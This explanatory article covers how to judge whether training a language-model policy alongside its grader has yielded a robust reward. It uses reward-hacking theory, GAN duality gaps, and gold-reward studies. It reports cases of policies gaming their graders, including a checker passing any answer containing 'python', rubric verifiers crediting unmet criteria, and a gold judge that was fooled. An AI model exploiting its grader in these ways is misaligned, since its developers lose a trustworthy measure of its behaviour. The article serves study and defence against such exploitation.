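# How to tell whether training a policy and its grader together has produced a robust reward

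## What would it mean for a policy and its grader to converge on a robust reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by scoring what it produces. When the policy is a language model, it writes several answers to a prompt, a grader gives each answer a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a reward model (a second neural network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer), a language model acting as a judge (perhaps with a rubric), or an ordinary program such as a suite of software tests (usually called a verifier).

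In co-training, developers look at how the policy earns its score, change the grader when they dislike what they find, and train the policy against the new version. After some rounds, the bad answers may stop appearing. The training logs can look the same whether the grader now rewards the right thing or still has flaws that the policy's answers no longer reveal.

### How a score becomes behaviour

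In group relative policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt and the grader scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The calculation uses only the grader's scores, which are a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality the designers want.

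A grader's score can diverge from the quality it is meant to measure because the grader reduces many features of a response to one number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as lossy compression, in which a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score. Many training set-ups also penalize the policy for its KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far its distribution of outputs has moved. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction, so the policy can pick up a bad habit, such as a sycophantic tone, without moving far.

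*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors in practice. Some errors are false negatives, where the grader rejects a correct answer. Four configurations of popular maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Others are false positives, where the grader accepts a wrong answer. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers, while a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of them. Some judges have even approved a response consisting of a single colon. According to the survey, the error rate is a poor guide to the damage, which depends mostly on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it.

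An exploit is a kind of answer that the grader scores high and the true reward scores low. *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a 2026 paper on testing verifiers, calls each instance of a grader accepting such an answer a "silent false positive". Reward hacking means using exploits to raise the proxy reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. By that definition, a policy that pads its answers but still earns a higher true reward than the base policy has not hacked the reward.

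Researchers can score answers by the true reward only for the few tasks that have an oracle, a source of correct verdicts on any answer, such as an exact rule for sums. A proof checker is only a partial oracle because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, it certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem. For other tasks, researchers substitute a gold reward, a more trusted score that they keep out of training.

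### The co-training loop

The loop runs roughly as follows.

1. The current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The grader scores them, and training moves the policy towards the high scorers.
3. Someone looks for answers that did not deserve their score, by reading samples, by comparing with a gold reward, or by training a second model to hunt for exploits.
4. The developers patch the grader so that the exploit stops paying, either by retraining it with the offending answers correctly labelled or by editing its code.
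5. Training resumes against the patched grader, and the policy writes a new batch.

Some versions have no explicit hunt. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies the version that grew out of learning from human preferences. The newest policy writes two answers to each prompt, a trusted labeller picks the better one, and a new reward model is trained on these comparisons, either alone or pooled with the old ones. The policy then trains against the new reward model. The process is repeated because, by the end of training, the policy's answers are unlike those the reward model was trained on. Fresh comparisons add the policy's current answers to the reward model's training data.

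Other designs make the search adversarial. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, first train a "hacker" policy to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model while an auditor learns to detect the resulting exploits from the reward model's internal activity. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), a discriminator keeps learning throughout training to tell the policy's chord sequences from real ones, and its output is part of the reward. The reward therefore keeps changing, which destabilises training.

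In all of these designs, a patch to the grader starts from answers that some policy has produced. The patch may well generalise to other answers, since retraining a network rarely changes its scores on the training examples alone, but the loop never checks answers that no policy has produced.

### Three things that go by the name of convergence

In the weakest sense, a policy and its grader have converged when the average score stops rising and the grader's training loss stops falling. This can happen without a robust reward. If every answer in a group earns the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy has nothing to learn from, whether the answers are all good or all bad. Such groups become more common with diversity collapse, the narrowing of a policy's outputs to a few kinds of answer.

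Equilibrium, a term from game theory, is a stronger condition in which neither side can gain by changing alone. The policy gains by scoring higher, and the grader usually gains by making fewer errors on the answers it is given. The best response to a frozen grader is the policy that scores highest against it, and exploitability is how much that policy gains over the current policy. In practice, researchers train an attacker to get a lower bound on exploitability.

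Developers want the grader to match the true reward on every answer the policy could be trained to produce, which is a far larger set than the answers it produces today. That set grows with the training budget and the model's ability, so a reward can only be robust relative to a stated class of policies. A grader is a robust reward for that class if no policy in it can raise its score while losing true reward.

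### The largest hidden loss

Full agreement is more than anyone needs, and it gives a yes or no where a size would be more useful. A better quantity to ask about is the largest loss of true reward among policies that the grader scores at least as high as the current one. Write $G(\pi)$ for the average score of a policy $\pi$, $R(\pi)$ for its average true reward, and $\Pi$ for the class of policies that training could reach. Then the largest hidden loss is

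$$L(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi,\ G(\pi') \ge G(\pi)} \left[ R(\pi) - R(\pi') \right].$$

The set includes the current policy, so $L$ is never negative. If $L$ is 0.5, some policy within reach would score at least as high with the grader but actually be worse by 0.5. Agreement makes $L$ zero, but $L$ can also be zero without it, because a grader that scores bad answers even lower than they deserve is inaccurate but harmless.

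The idea comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which calls a pair of reward functions hackable relative to a set of policies $\Pi$ if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in $\Pi$ in opposite orders. Its main result is that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), every pair of rewards is hackable unless one reward is constant or the two rank every policy identically. Non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist over any finite set of policies. A claim that a reward is robust is therefore not very informative unless it specifies $\Pi$.

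Unlike Skalse and colleagues' definition, $L$ is a quantity and counts ties in proxy reward. To see why ties matter, suppose their cleaning robot's true reward is 1 for each of three rooms, while the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues class this pair as unhackable, since the proxy never ranks a worse policy strictly above a better one. But a robot that cleans all three rooms could stop cleaning the kitchen and keep its proxy score of 2 while its true reward falls from 3 to 2, so $L$ is 1. Training on the proxy neither rewards nor penalizes this change.

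### Four kinds of answer

An invented example illustrates the quantity. A policy can give honest, padded, flattering or garbled answers. The table lists the actual value of each kind of answer and the reward the grader gives it as the grader is patched twice.

| Answer | True value | Score at the start | Score once padding is fixed | Score once flattery is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
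| Padded | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Garbled | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The policy writes a garbled answer about once in a million samples. In an early group of two honest answers, one padded answer and one flattering answer, the mean score is 0.775, and the advantages are about −0.90 for each honest answer, +1.51 for the padded one and +0.30 for the flattering one. Training therefore makes honest answers less likely and padded answers more likely, until the policy pads nearly everything. By then the proxy reward is 0.9 and the true reward is 0.4.

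Someone notices and patches the grader so that padding gets its true reward. Flattery is now the highest-scoring answer the policy commonly gives, so it takes over, with a proxy reward of 0.8 and a true reward of 0.3, which is lower than before the patch. A second patch corrects the score for flattery. The policy then settles on honest answers, and the proxy and true rewards are both 0.7. Both curves are flat, with no measurable gap between them.

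The garbled answer still scores 0.95. A policy that gave only garbled answers would outscore the current one and be worth nothing, so the largest hidden loss is 0.7. At the padding stage it was 0.4, and at the flattery stage 0.3. It is now higher than at either stage, and not because the grader got worse. There is simply more true reward to lose. (By the same logic $L$ would be zero for a policy that gave only garbled answers, since nothing is worse, so the figure means little without the level of true reward beside it.)

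Sampling would probably have missed the exploit. The chance that 100,000 samples contain at least one garbled answer is $1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000}$, or about 9.5%, and a 95% chance requires roughly three million samples. Because the exploit is so rare, the developers never see it, and for now it does them little harm. That could easily change. If a garbled answer appears in a group with three honest ones, its advantage is about +1.73, against −0.58 for each of the others, so the update strongly favours it. One such update may not make the habit stick, but it makes garbled answers more likely.

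So flat curves do not imply agreement. But the example is not an equilibrium, because the policy could gain 0.25 by switching to garbled answers. It only appears to be one if the optimiser never tries that switch. It becomes an equilibrium if we lower the garbled score from 0.95 to 0.7 and have the policy give only honest answers. The policy then gains nothing by switching. The grader has nothing to gain either, because it makes no error on the answers it is given, but the hidden loss is still 0.7.

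An equilibrium can also form around a visible exploit. If human labelers like flattery and rate it 0.8, a grader retrained on their labels keeps scoring it 0.8 and the policy keeps flattering, so the equilibrium holds. Wang and colleagues argue that policies and graders that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots broadly like this one. Their claim is an interpretation in a survey, not a measured frequency, but consistently wrong labels are enough to make such an equilibrium possible.

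The garbled answer has a close counterpart in a real experiment. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) altered an exact checker for arithmetic problems so that it also passed any answer containing the word "python". Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained against this checker, learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary result. It solved 0.6% of test problems on the first try, compared with 85.6% when trained with the unaltered checker. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been tuned to follow instructions, never wrote the word during training, and its training curve resembled the one from the unaltered checker. Someone who saw only that run would have had no reason to suspect the checker, even though it had the same fault.

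Reading the logs more carefully may not help. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting wrongly accepted answers, and that it can be insufficient to determine which answers were correct. The proof assumes a fixed grader and an idealised, continuous form of learning, so it does not apply directly to a loop that receives outside labels every round. It does suggest that judging whether the reward is robust requires evidence from outside the scores.

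Wolf and colleagues say that repeated retraining might resolve a policy's overfitting to its grader, postpone it, or keep it going in different forms. In their simulations, the overfitting shrank over four rounds but did not disappear. All three outcomes are possible in the example once both readings are 0.7. If someone searches beyond the policy's usual output, finds the garbled answer and patches the grader to score it zero, then no policy worth less than the honest one scores as high, and $L$ is zero. If nobody looks, the garbled answer may surface later, in a longer run or under a model that explores more. A later patch could also cause a different problem, for example by making the retrained grader over-reward curt answers or reward flattery again. The return of flattery would be a recurrence, meaning the return of an exploit that an earlier version had blocked.

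## Why do flat training losses not show that the two sides have converged?

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the best-studied case of two neural networks trained against each other. One network, the generator, turns random noise into samples such as images. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data rather than the generator. The generator corresponds roughly to a policy and the discriminator to its grader. GAN loss curves are known to be hard to interpret.

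### A loss measured against a moving opponent

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, defined training as a game over a single value:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

$D(x)$ is the discriminator's probability that $x$ is real, and $G(z)$ is the sample the generator makes from noise $z$. The discriminator raises $V$ by giving real samples high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities. The generator lowers $V$ by producing samples that the discriminator rates as real.

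The best discriminator against a fixed generator with output distribution $p_g$ outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$. If the generator reproduces the data exactly, this output is 1/2 everywhere, and $V$ is $\log\frac12+\log\frac12=-\log 4$, or about −1.386. For any other generator, the best discriminator's value exceeds −log 4 by twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are equal. The proof that training makes the generator match the data assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator once for each generator update.

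A value of −1.386 in the logs doesn't show that the two sides have converged, because a discriminator that outputs 1/2 for every input gives that value whatever the generator produces. Suppose the real data consists of two equally common images, a cat and a dog, and the generator has collapsed to producing only the cat. If the discriminator is stuck at 1/2, the training log records −1.386, the same as for a perfect generator. The best discriminator would output 1/3 for the cat and 1 for the dog, which gives $\frac12\log\frac13+\frac12\log 1+\log\frac23$, or about −0.955, but the log doesn't include that value.

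*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, traces the difficulty to each network's loss depending on parameters that only the other network controls. In ordinary supervised learning, the data stay fixed, so a falling loss on held-out examples means progress. In a GAN, the loss can stay flat because both networks are improving at the same pace or because neither is improving.

Real loss curves are just as ambiguous. In *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) trained a GAN on points arranged in a ring of clusters, choosing settings that made it converge, collapse or diverge. In the converged run, the discriminator's loss fell, the generator's rose, and both levelled off. The other two runs behaved similarly, and the average losses were much lower in the diverging run than in the converged one. In *On Characterizing GAN Convergence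 Through Proximal Duality Gap*, Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021) plotted the losses of a different type of GAN trained on small photographs. In its converged run, the generator's loss fell and the discriminator's rose, so even the direction of the curves is not a reliable sign of convergence across set-ups.

### Going round in circles

In the smallest game with this problem, two players each choose one number, and the payoff is $f(x,y)=xy$. One player chooses $x$ to minimize the payoff, and the other chooses $y$ to maximize it. The equilibrium is (0, 0), where the payoff is zero and neither player can change it alone.

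Suppose both players take a gradient step of size $h$ at the same moment. Then $x$ becomes $x-hy$ and $y$ becomes $y+hx$. The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

$$(x-hy)^2+(y+hx)^2=(1+h^2)(x^2+y^2),$$

because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore moves the pair further out, however small $h$ is. *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities* (2018) derives the same factor for a two-parameter part of a GAN, so the spiral is not peculiar to the toy game.

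The payoff alone leaves out what each player could gain by moving while the other stays put. The duality gap adds up those two gains:

$$DG(x,y)=\max_{y'}f(x,y')-\min_{x'}f(x',y).$$

For games with any number of players, the corresponding sum of gains is called NashConv. If both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, the first term is $|x|$ and the second is $-|y|$, so the gap is $|x|+|y|$. The table follows the game from (0.5, 0) with $h=0.1$.

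| Step | x | y | Loss xy | Distance from equilibrium | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.363 | 0.372 | 0.135 | 0.520 | 0.736 |
| 16 | −0.013 | 0.541 | −0.007 | 0.541 | 0.554 |
| 63 | 0.684 | −0.003 | −0.002 | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| 126 | 0.936 | −0.008 | −0.007 | 0.936 | 0.943 |

At the start, the loss is exactly its equilibrium value, yet the second player could raise the payoff from 0 to 0.5 by moving $y$ to 1. After 63 steps, the pair has circled the equilibrium almost exactly once and is further from it than at the start, but the loss is again close to zero. The loss averages about −0.009 over that turn, so a smoothed curve would look flat and sit almost exactly at the equilibrium value. The duality gap fluctuates within each turn, but it never comes near zero and grows from one turn to the next.

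Unlike in this example, most people who train GANs update the two networks alternately, as *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) points out. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that alternating updates in this game stay bounded instead of spiraling outward, but do not converge to the equilibrium, so the loss keeps oscillating around zero.

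### Measuring the gap in real GANs

Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed the duality gap as a convergence measure for GANs. To estimate it, they pause training and make two copies of the generator and discriminator. In the first copy they freeze the generator and train the discriminator further, and in the second they do the reverse. The gap is the value of the game in the first copy minus its value in the second. They use separate data to train the GAN, train the copies and compute the gap, since reusing samples would bias the estimate.

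For networks of unlimited capacity, they proved that the gap is at least as large as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated data. A true gap of zero therefore means that the generator matches the data, but a loss of −log 4 does not. (Their objective halves both terms of $V$, so its ideal value is −log 2.) In the cat-and-dog example, the gap on their scale is about 0.22, even though the loss is at its ideal value.

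The first experiments used mixtures of 8, 20 and 25 clusters, where the true distribution is known. The duality gap went to zero in every stable run and stayed large, often with big swings, when the generator jumped from cluster to cluster. In a GAN trained on handwritten digits, the generator settled on a single digit, and the gap curve was again flat, but above zero. The gap's target is known to be zero, so its level is informative even when the curve is flat.

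In another experiment, where stopping at the right moment mattered, an unregularised GAN learned a difficult mixture and then collapsed. Its gap was small until about 40,000 steps and rose afterwards. On simulated maps of matter in the universe, the gap's correlations with three physical statistics of sample quality were 0.53, 0.38 and 0.71.

When Grnarova and colleagues compared four GAN variants on small photographs, the gap ranked them in the same order as two standard image-quality scores. Within the training of one unregularised variant, however, the gap had a correlation of only 0.32 with one of those scores, while the half of the gap that tests only the generator had a correlation of 0.88. They suggest that the generator was improving while the discriminator got worse. That would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to keep the discriminator, and it could not be detected by measuring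 image quality alone.

### When the search for a better opponent stalls

Computing the exact gap is intractable for neural networks, so the estimate depends on how good the trained opponents are. Sidheekh and colleagues found a systematic failure in the 2020 paper. The usual estimate saves time by starting each opponent from the current network's parameters. If all gradients are zero at that point, the opponents stay where they are, the two terms are equal, and the estimated gap is zero. This happens at a genuine equilibrium, but also at stationary points where one player could do much better by moving some distance away.

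They demonstrated it on a function of two numbers:

$$f(x,y)=e^{-0.01(x^2+y^2)}\left[(0.3x^2+y)^2+(x+0.5y^2)^2\right],$$

where $x$ maximises and $y$ minimises. At (0, 0) both gradients are zero, but the point is a minimum in $x$ as well as in $y$, which is the worst place for the maximising player to be. The usual estimate of the gap there was 0.00. The authors then nudged each opponent's starting point by a small random amount before training it, and the estimate became 49.217. At a real local equilibrium of the same function, the two methods gave 0.001 and 0.002.

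Even 49 is far too low. With $y$ held at 0, the payoff peaks at about 515, where $x$ is about 14. The minimising player has nothing to gain at (0, 0), so the true gap is about 515 if $x$ can range freely. The nudge got the search moving, but the search stopped early, and no one could have known that from the number 49 alone.

In GANs trained on the cluster datasets, the usual estimate settled near zero in almost every run, including those that had collapsed or diverged. The nudged estimate stayed near zero for converged runs and was positive in most of the failures. Results were similar on handwritten digits, clothing images, small photographs and faces. However, the usual estimate did detect the gap in Grnarova and colleagues' collapsed digit generator. The most likely reason is that their run had not settled at a point where the opponents stall, though the two papers also used different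 networks and settings.

The size of the nudge is a free choice, and in converged runs the estimate rises gradually as the nudge gets larger. Sidheekh and colleagues set the size by the spread of the network's weights, a choice that separated good runs from bad ones in their tests. This rule of thumb doesn't guarantee that the opponents are close to the best available.

### Good images without an equilibrium

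The opposite error is also possible, because the gap can be large even when the generator is good. In 2021, Sidheekh and colleagues trained a GAN on small photographs for 100 epochs (passes through the data), until it produced convincing images. They then froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. Its loss fell further, but the images got visibly worse. At a local equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered its loss this way. The researchers also checked the curvature of the loss surface, which confirmed that the pair was not at a local equilibrium.

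The generator had exploited the discriminator, as a policy can exploit a grader. The discriminator guided training well enough while it kept adapting, but when held fixed it rewarded worse images.

The paper's remedy is the proximal duality gap, which lets the discriminator respond when the generator moves. In place of $V(D,G)$, the term that tests the discriminator uses

$$V^{\lambda}(D,G)=\max_{\tilde D}\left[V(\tilde D,G)-\lambda\lVert\tilde D-D\rVert^2\right],$$

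where $\tilde D$ is an adjusted discriminator and $\lambda$ sets the price of adjusting. A very high price makes any response too costly and recovers the ordinary gap. At a price of zero, the discriminator can re-optimise completely after each move by the generator.

At (0, 0.5) in the $xy$ game, the minimising player $x$, which stands in for the generator, is already at its equilibrium choice, and only $y$ is off. The ordinary gap is 0.5, because $x$ could move to −1 and bring the payoff down to −0.5. The proximal gap with $\lambda=0.1$ is only $0.1\times0.5^2=0.025$, because $y$ would shift in response and limit what $x$ could gain. A fault in $y$ therefore adds little to the proximal gap if $y$ could repair it in time.

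The proximal gap seems better than the ordinary one for judging generators. During training, it correlated more strongly with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard score of image quality in which lower is better. The correlation was 0.738 for the proximal gap and 0.213 for the ordinary gap on small photographs, and 0.699 and 0.263 on faces. On handwritten digits, where the pair was apparently closer to an equilibrium, it was 0.957 and 0.845. All these correlations come from one type of GAN with $\lambda$ at 0.1. At the end of training, the proximal gap was near zero for any $\lambda$ up to 1, but it rose sharply beyond about 10 for photographs and faces, and beyond about 10,000 for digits.

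Whether the leniency is appropriate depends on what happens to the grader afterwards. If developers will keep patching it, an exploit that a small patch would fix may be tolerable. If they plan to freeze it and train a new policy against it, they need the ordinary gap, because a frozen grader won't change when the policy finds an exploit.

### A better loss, and a measure from outside

In *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou tried to make the loss informative. They replaced the discriminator with a critic, which outputs an unbounded score that can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. For the best critic, the average score on real data minus the average on generated data is proportional to the earth mover's distance, the least work (mass times distance) needed to reshape one distribution into the other.

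*Wasserstein GAN* illustrates the advantage of the earth mover's distance with two parallel lines of points a distance $\theta$ apart. The earth mover's distance between the lines is $|\theta|$, so it shrinks as they approach each other, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at log 2 until they coincide. In the paper's experiments with standard GANs, an estimate of that divergence often stayed near its maximum, log 2 (about 0.69), including in some runs that produced meaningful images and in others that had collapsed to a single nonsensical one.

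Arjovsky and colleagues claimed "a meaningful loss metric" that correlates with the generator's convergence and with sample quality. On pictures of bedrooms, the loss fell as the images improved with two different generators. In a third run, with learning rates set far too high, the loss stayed constant and the images stayed bad. A flat Wasserstein loss can therefore mean that training has failed, and the loss's value may not show whether it has, because its scale depends on the critic's architecture. Arjovsky and colleagues did not offer the loss as a way to evaluate generative models, and they noted that a critic's limited capacity makes it hard to know how close the estimate is to the true distance. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) adds that the theory requires a critic trained to convergence, which is rarely achievable, and that such a critic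 would overfit the training set anyway.

Practitioners came to rely on measures that stand outside the game. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID, which passes real and generated images through Inception, a network already trained to classify photographs, and compares the features it computes. If the real images' features have mean $m_w$ and covariance $C_w$, and the generated ones $m$ and $C$, then

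$$\text{FID}=\lVert m-m_w\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\left(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right).$$

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the real feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator that always produces an image with the average feature value, 0, gets an FID of 1. A generator whose feature is −1 or +1 equally often gets an FID of 0, although its distribution is quite different from the real one. So FID can also miss differences between distributions. It is still useful because neither the generator nor the discriminator trains on it, and the Inception network and the real images stay the same throughout.

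Heusel and colleagues showed that FID rises steadily as they add noise, blur or other damage to real images. They used it to decide when to stop training, because for some models it began to rise again. FID works only for images, so they compared short character sequences when they tested a text model. It is also less useful for images unlike the photographs Inception was trained on. On the maps of matter in the universe, FID's correlations with the three physical statistics were 0.40, 0.21 and 0.34, all lower than the duality gap's.

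### How far the comparison with graders goes

The point about GAN losses applies more or less directly to graders, since a policy's score and a grader's error rate each depend on the other side's current state. The opponent can also stall, as it can in a GAN. For example, an attacker that starts from the honest policy in the earlier example would almost never sample a garbled answer, so it would probably find nothing to gain.

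The comparison with GANs fails when there is no real data to use as a reference. A GAN's discriminator gets correct labels because the developers know which samples came from the dataset. A zero gap implies a matching distribution because the objective includes real data, which FID also needs. For open-ended work such as advice or a research plan, there may be no set of samples that defines the right output. A collection of excellent human answers helps only partly, since a discriminator trained on it rewards resemblance to those answers and would label a better answer of an unfamiliar kind as fake. The adversarial training on chord sequences is closest to a GAN in this respect, because it had real music to compare with.

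Without such a reference, the grader learns from labelers' judgments, so the gap measures convergence only relative to their labels. If the labelers favor flattery, an equilibrium that rewards flattery would have a gap of zero.

Another difference is that GAN developers usually want the generator and can discard the discriminator, whereas developers who want a robust reward have to keep the grader. At the ideal solution, a GAN's discriminator outputs 1/2 for everything, so it would be useless as a reward. For a robust reward, the relevant half of the duality gap is measured by freezing the grader and training a new policy against it. A higher score for the new policy is a problem only if its answers are worse. Anyone can check this for images by looking at them, but for open-ended answers, someone has to judge quality independently of the policy and grader.

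## What does a held-out gold reward show, and when does it mislead?

People can judge answers independently of the policy and its grader, but paying them to read thousands of answers at every stage of training is expensive. Researchers often treat a stronger model's scores as the true reward instead. The stronger model labels a set of answers, a smaller grader learns from the labels, and the policy trains against that grader. At intervals, the stronger model also scores the policy's answers, but researchers never use these gold scores to update the policy.

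If the grader's score and the gold score rise together, the policy has improved by the gold model's standard. If the grader's score rises while the gold score falls, the policy is probably exploiting mistakes that only the grader makes. Exploiting a mistake that both models make raises both scores, so comparing them doesn't reveal it.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

The best-known use of this design is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons, then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each one.

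The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curve fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold reward, $a$ sets how quickly the policy improves and $b$ sets how quickly exploitation erodes the improvement. The slope is $a - b - b\log d$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and its height is $b$ times that distance. With the invented values $a=1$ and $b=0.3$, the peak is near $d=10.3$ and about 3.1 high.

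| $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 |

At a distance of 28, the policy has lost all the gold reward it gained. The grader's own score doesn't show this loss, because in these experiments it kept growing roughly in proportion to $d$.

The peak is sensitive to $b$. Lowering $b$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak out to a distance of about 20 and raises the gold score there to 5.0. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of $a$ fitted graders of every size, while $b$ shrank as the graders grew. Larger graders therefore delayed the decline in gold score but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't measurably raise the gold score at a given distance, and acted much like stopping early. The gold score for a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as for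 the smaller policy.

The formula describes one round of training against a frozen grader, with models from the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues also extended it to repeated retraining, on assumptions they had not tested. They warned that it might break down once policies could deliberately manipulate a grader. They also noted that their set-up measures only the mismatch between the grader and the gold labels, not between those labels and what people want.

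*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from the same rise and fall in the gold score and examines how the peak, and so the KL budget, should depend on the number of comparisons used to train the grader. In experiments with newer models, the gold score again rose and fell under some graders, but under others it kept rising even though the answers had become useless.

### The share of new credit that is wrong

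An average gold score can show a gap without showing what the policy did to cause it. A more detailed measure is possible when the grader uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the criteria a policy had newly been credited with meeting were credited wrongly.

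They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. A language model, the training verifier, decided whether each answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. For the gold reward they used a panel of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics. At checkpoint $t$, the exploitation rate is

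$$E_t=\frac{\text{total weight of the criteria in } B_t}{\text{total weight of the criteria in } A_t}.$$

Here $A_t$ contains the criteria, across all test prompts, that the training verifier credits at the current checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one. $B_t$ contains the criteria in $A_t$ that all three panel members reject. If a policy earns ten new credits of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 0.4. The measure is deliberately conservative, since the rate would drop to 0.3 if just one panel member credited one of those four.

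Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak training verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, judged by the panel's majority vote. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%, respectively. The researchers then measured the exploitation rate every 25 training steps on 300 test prompts in each subject.

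| Training verifier | Medical exploitation rate | Science exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rise in the share of new credit that is wrong is better evidence of exploitation than a high share. A verifier that makes random mistakes will wrongly credit a few unmet criteria at every checkpoint, whatever the policy does. If it wrongly credits 50 criteria while the policy learns to meet another 50, half of the new credit is wrong even though the policy has exploited nothing. Random mistakes do not explain why that share rose by 26 percentage points in medicine under GPT-4o-mini. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise.

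The policies earned wrong credits in three ways. In 36.0% of 53,447 cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, the verifier credited something the answer did not state, and in 29.4% it accepted a vague or merely related statement. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

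The panel's preference reversed when it judged without the rubric. With the rubric, its members preferred the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized errors or padding. A gold reward that uses the grader's rubric will miss the same flaws the grader misses because the rubric omits them.

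### A gold judge that the policy fooled

Even an overall judgment from a strong model can fail. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-reward design with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. This open-weight reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, scored answers from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters learned to grade from about 164,000 examples.

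The non-reasoning graders learned to output a score directly. The reasoning graders first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, then learned through reinforcement learning to match its scores. Three policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, trained against the graders for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored their responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

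The two kinds of grader agreed with the gold judge about equally well on a fixed set of answers, but training against them gave very different results. On a scale where 100 is perfect, agreement was 87.8 for the non-reasoning grader with 14 billion parameters and 85.9 for the reasoning grader with 4 billion.

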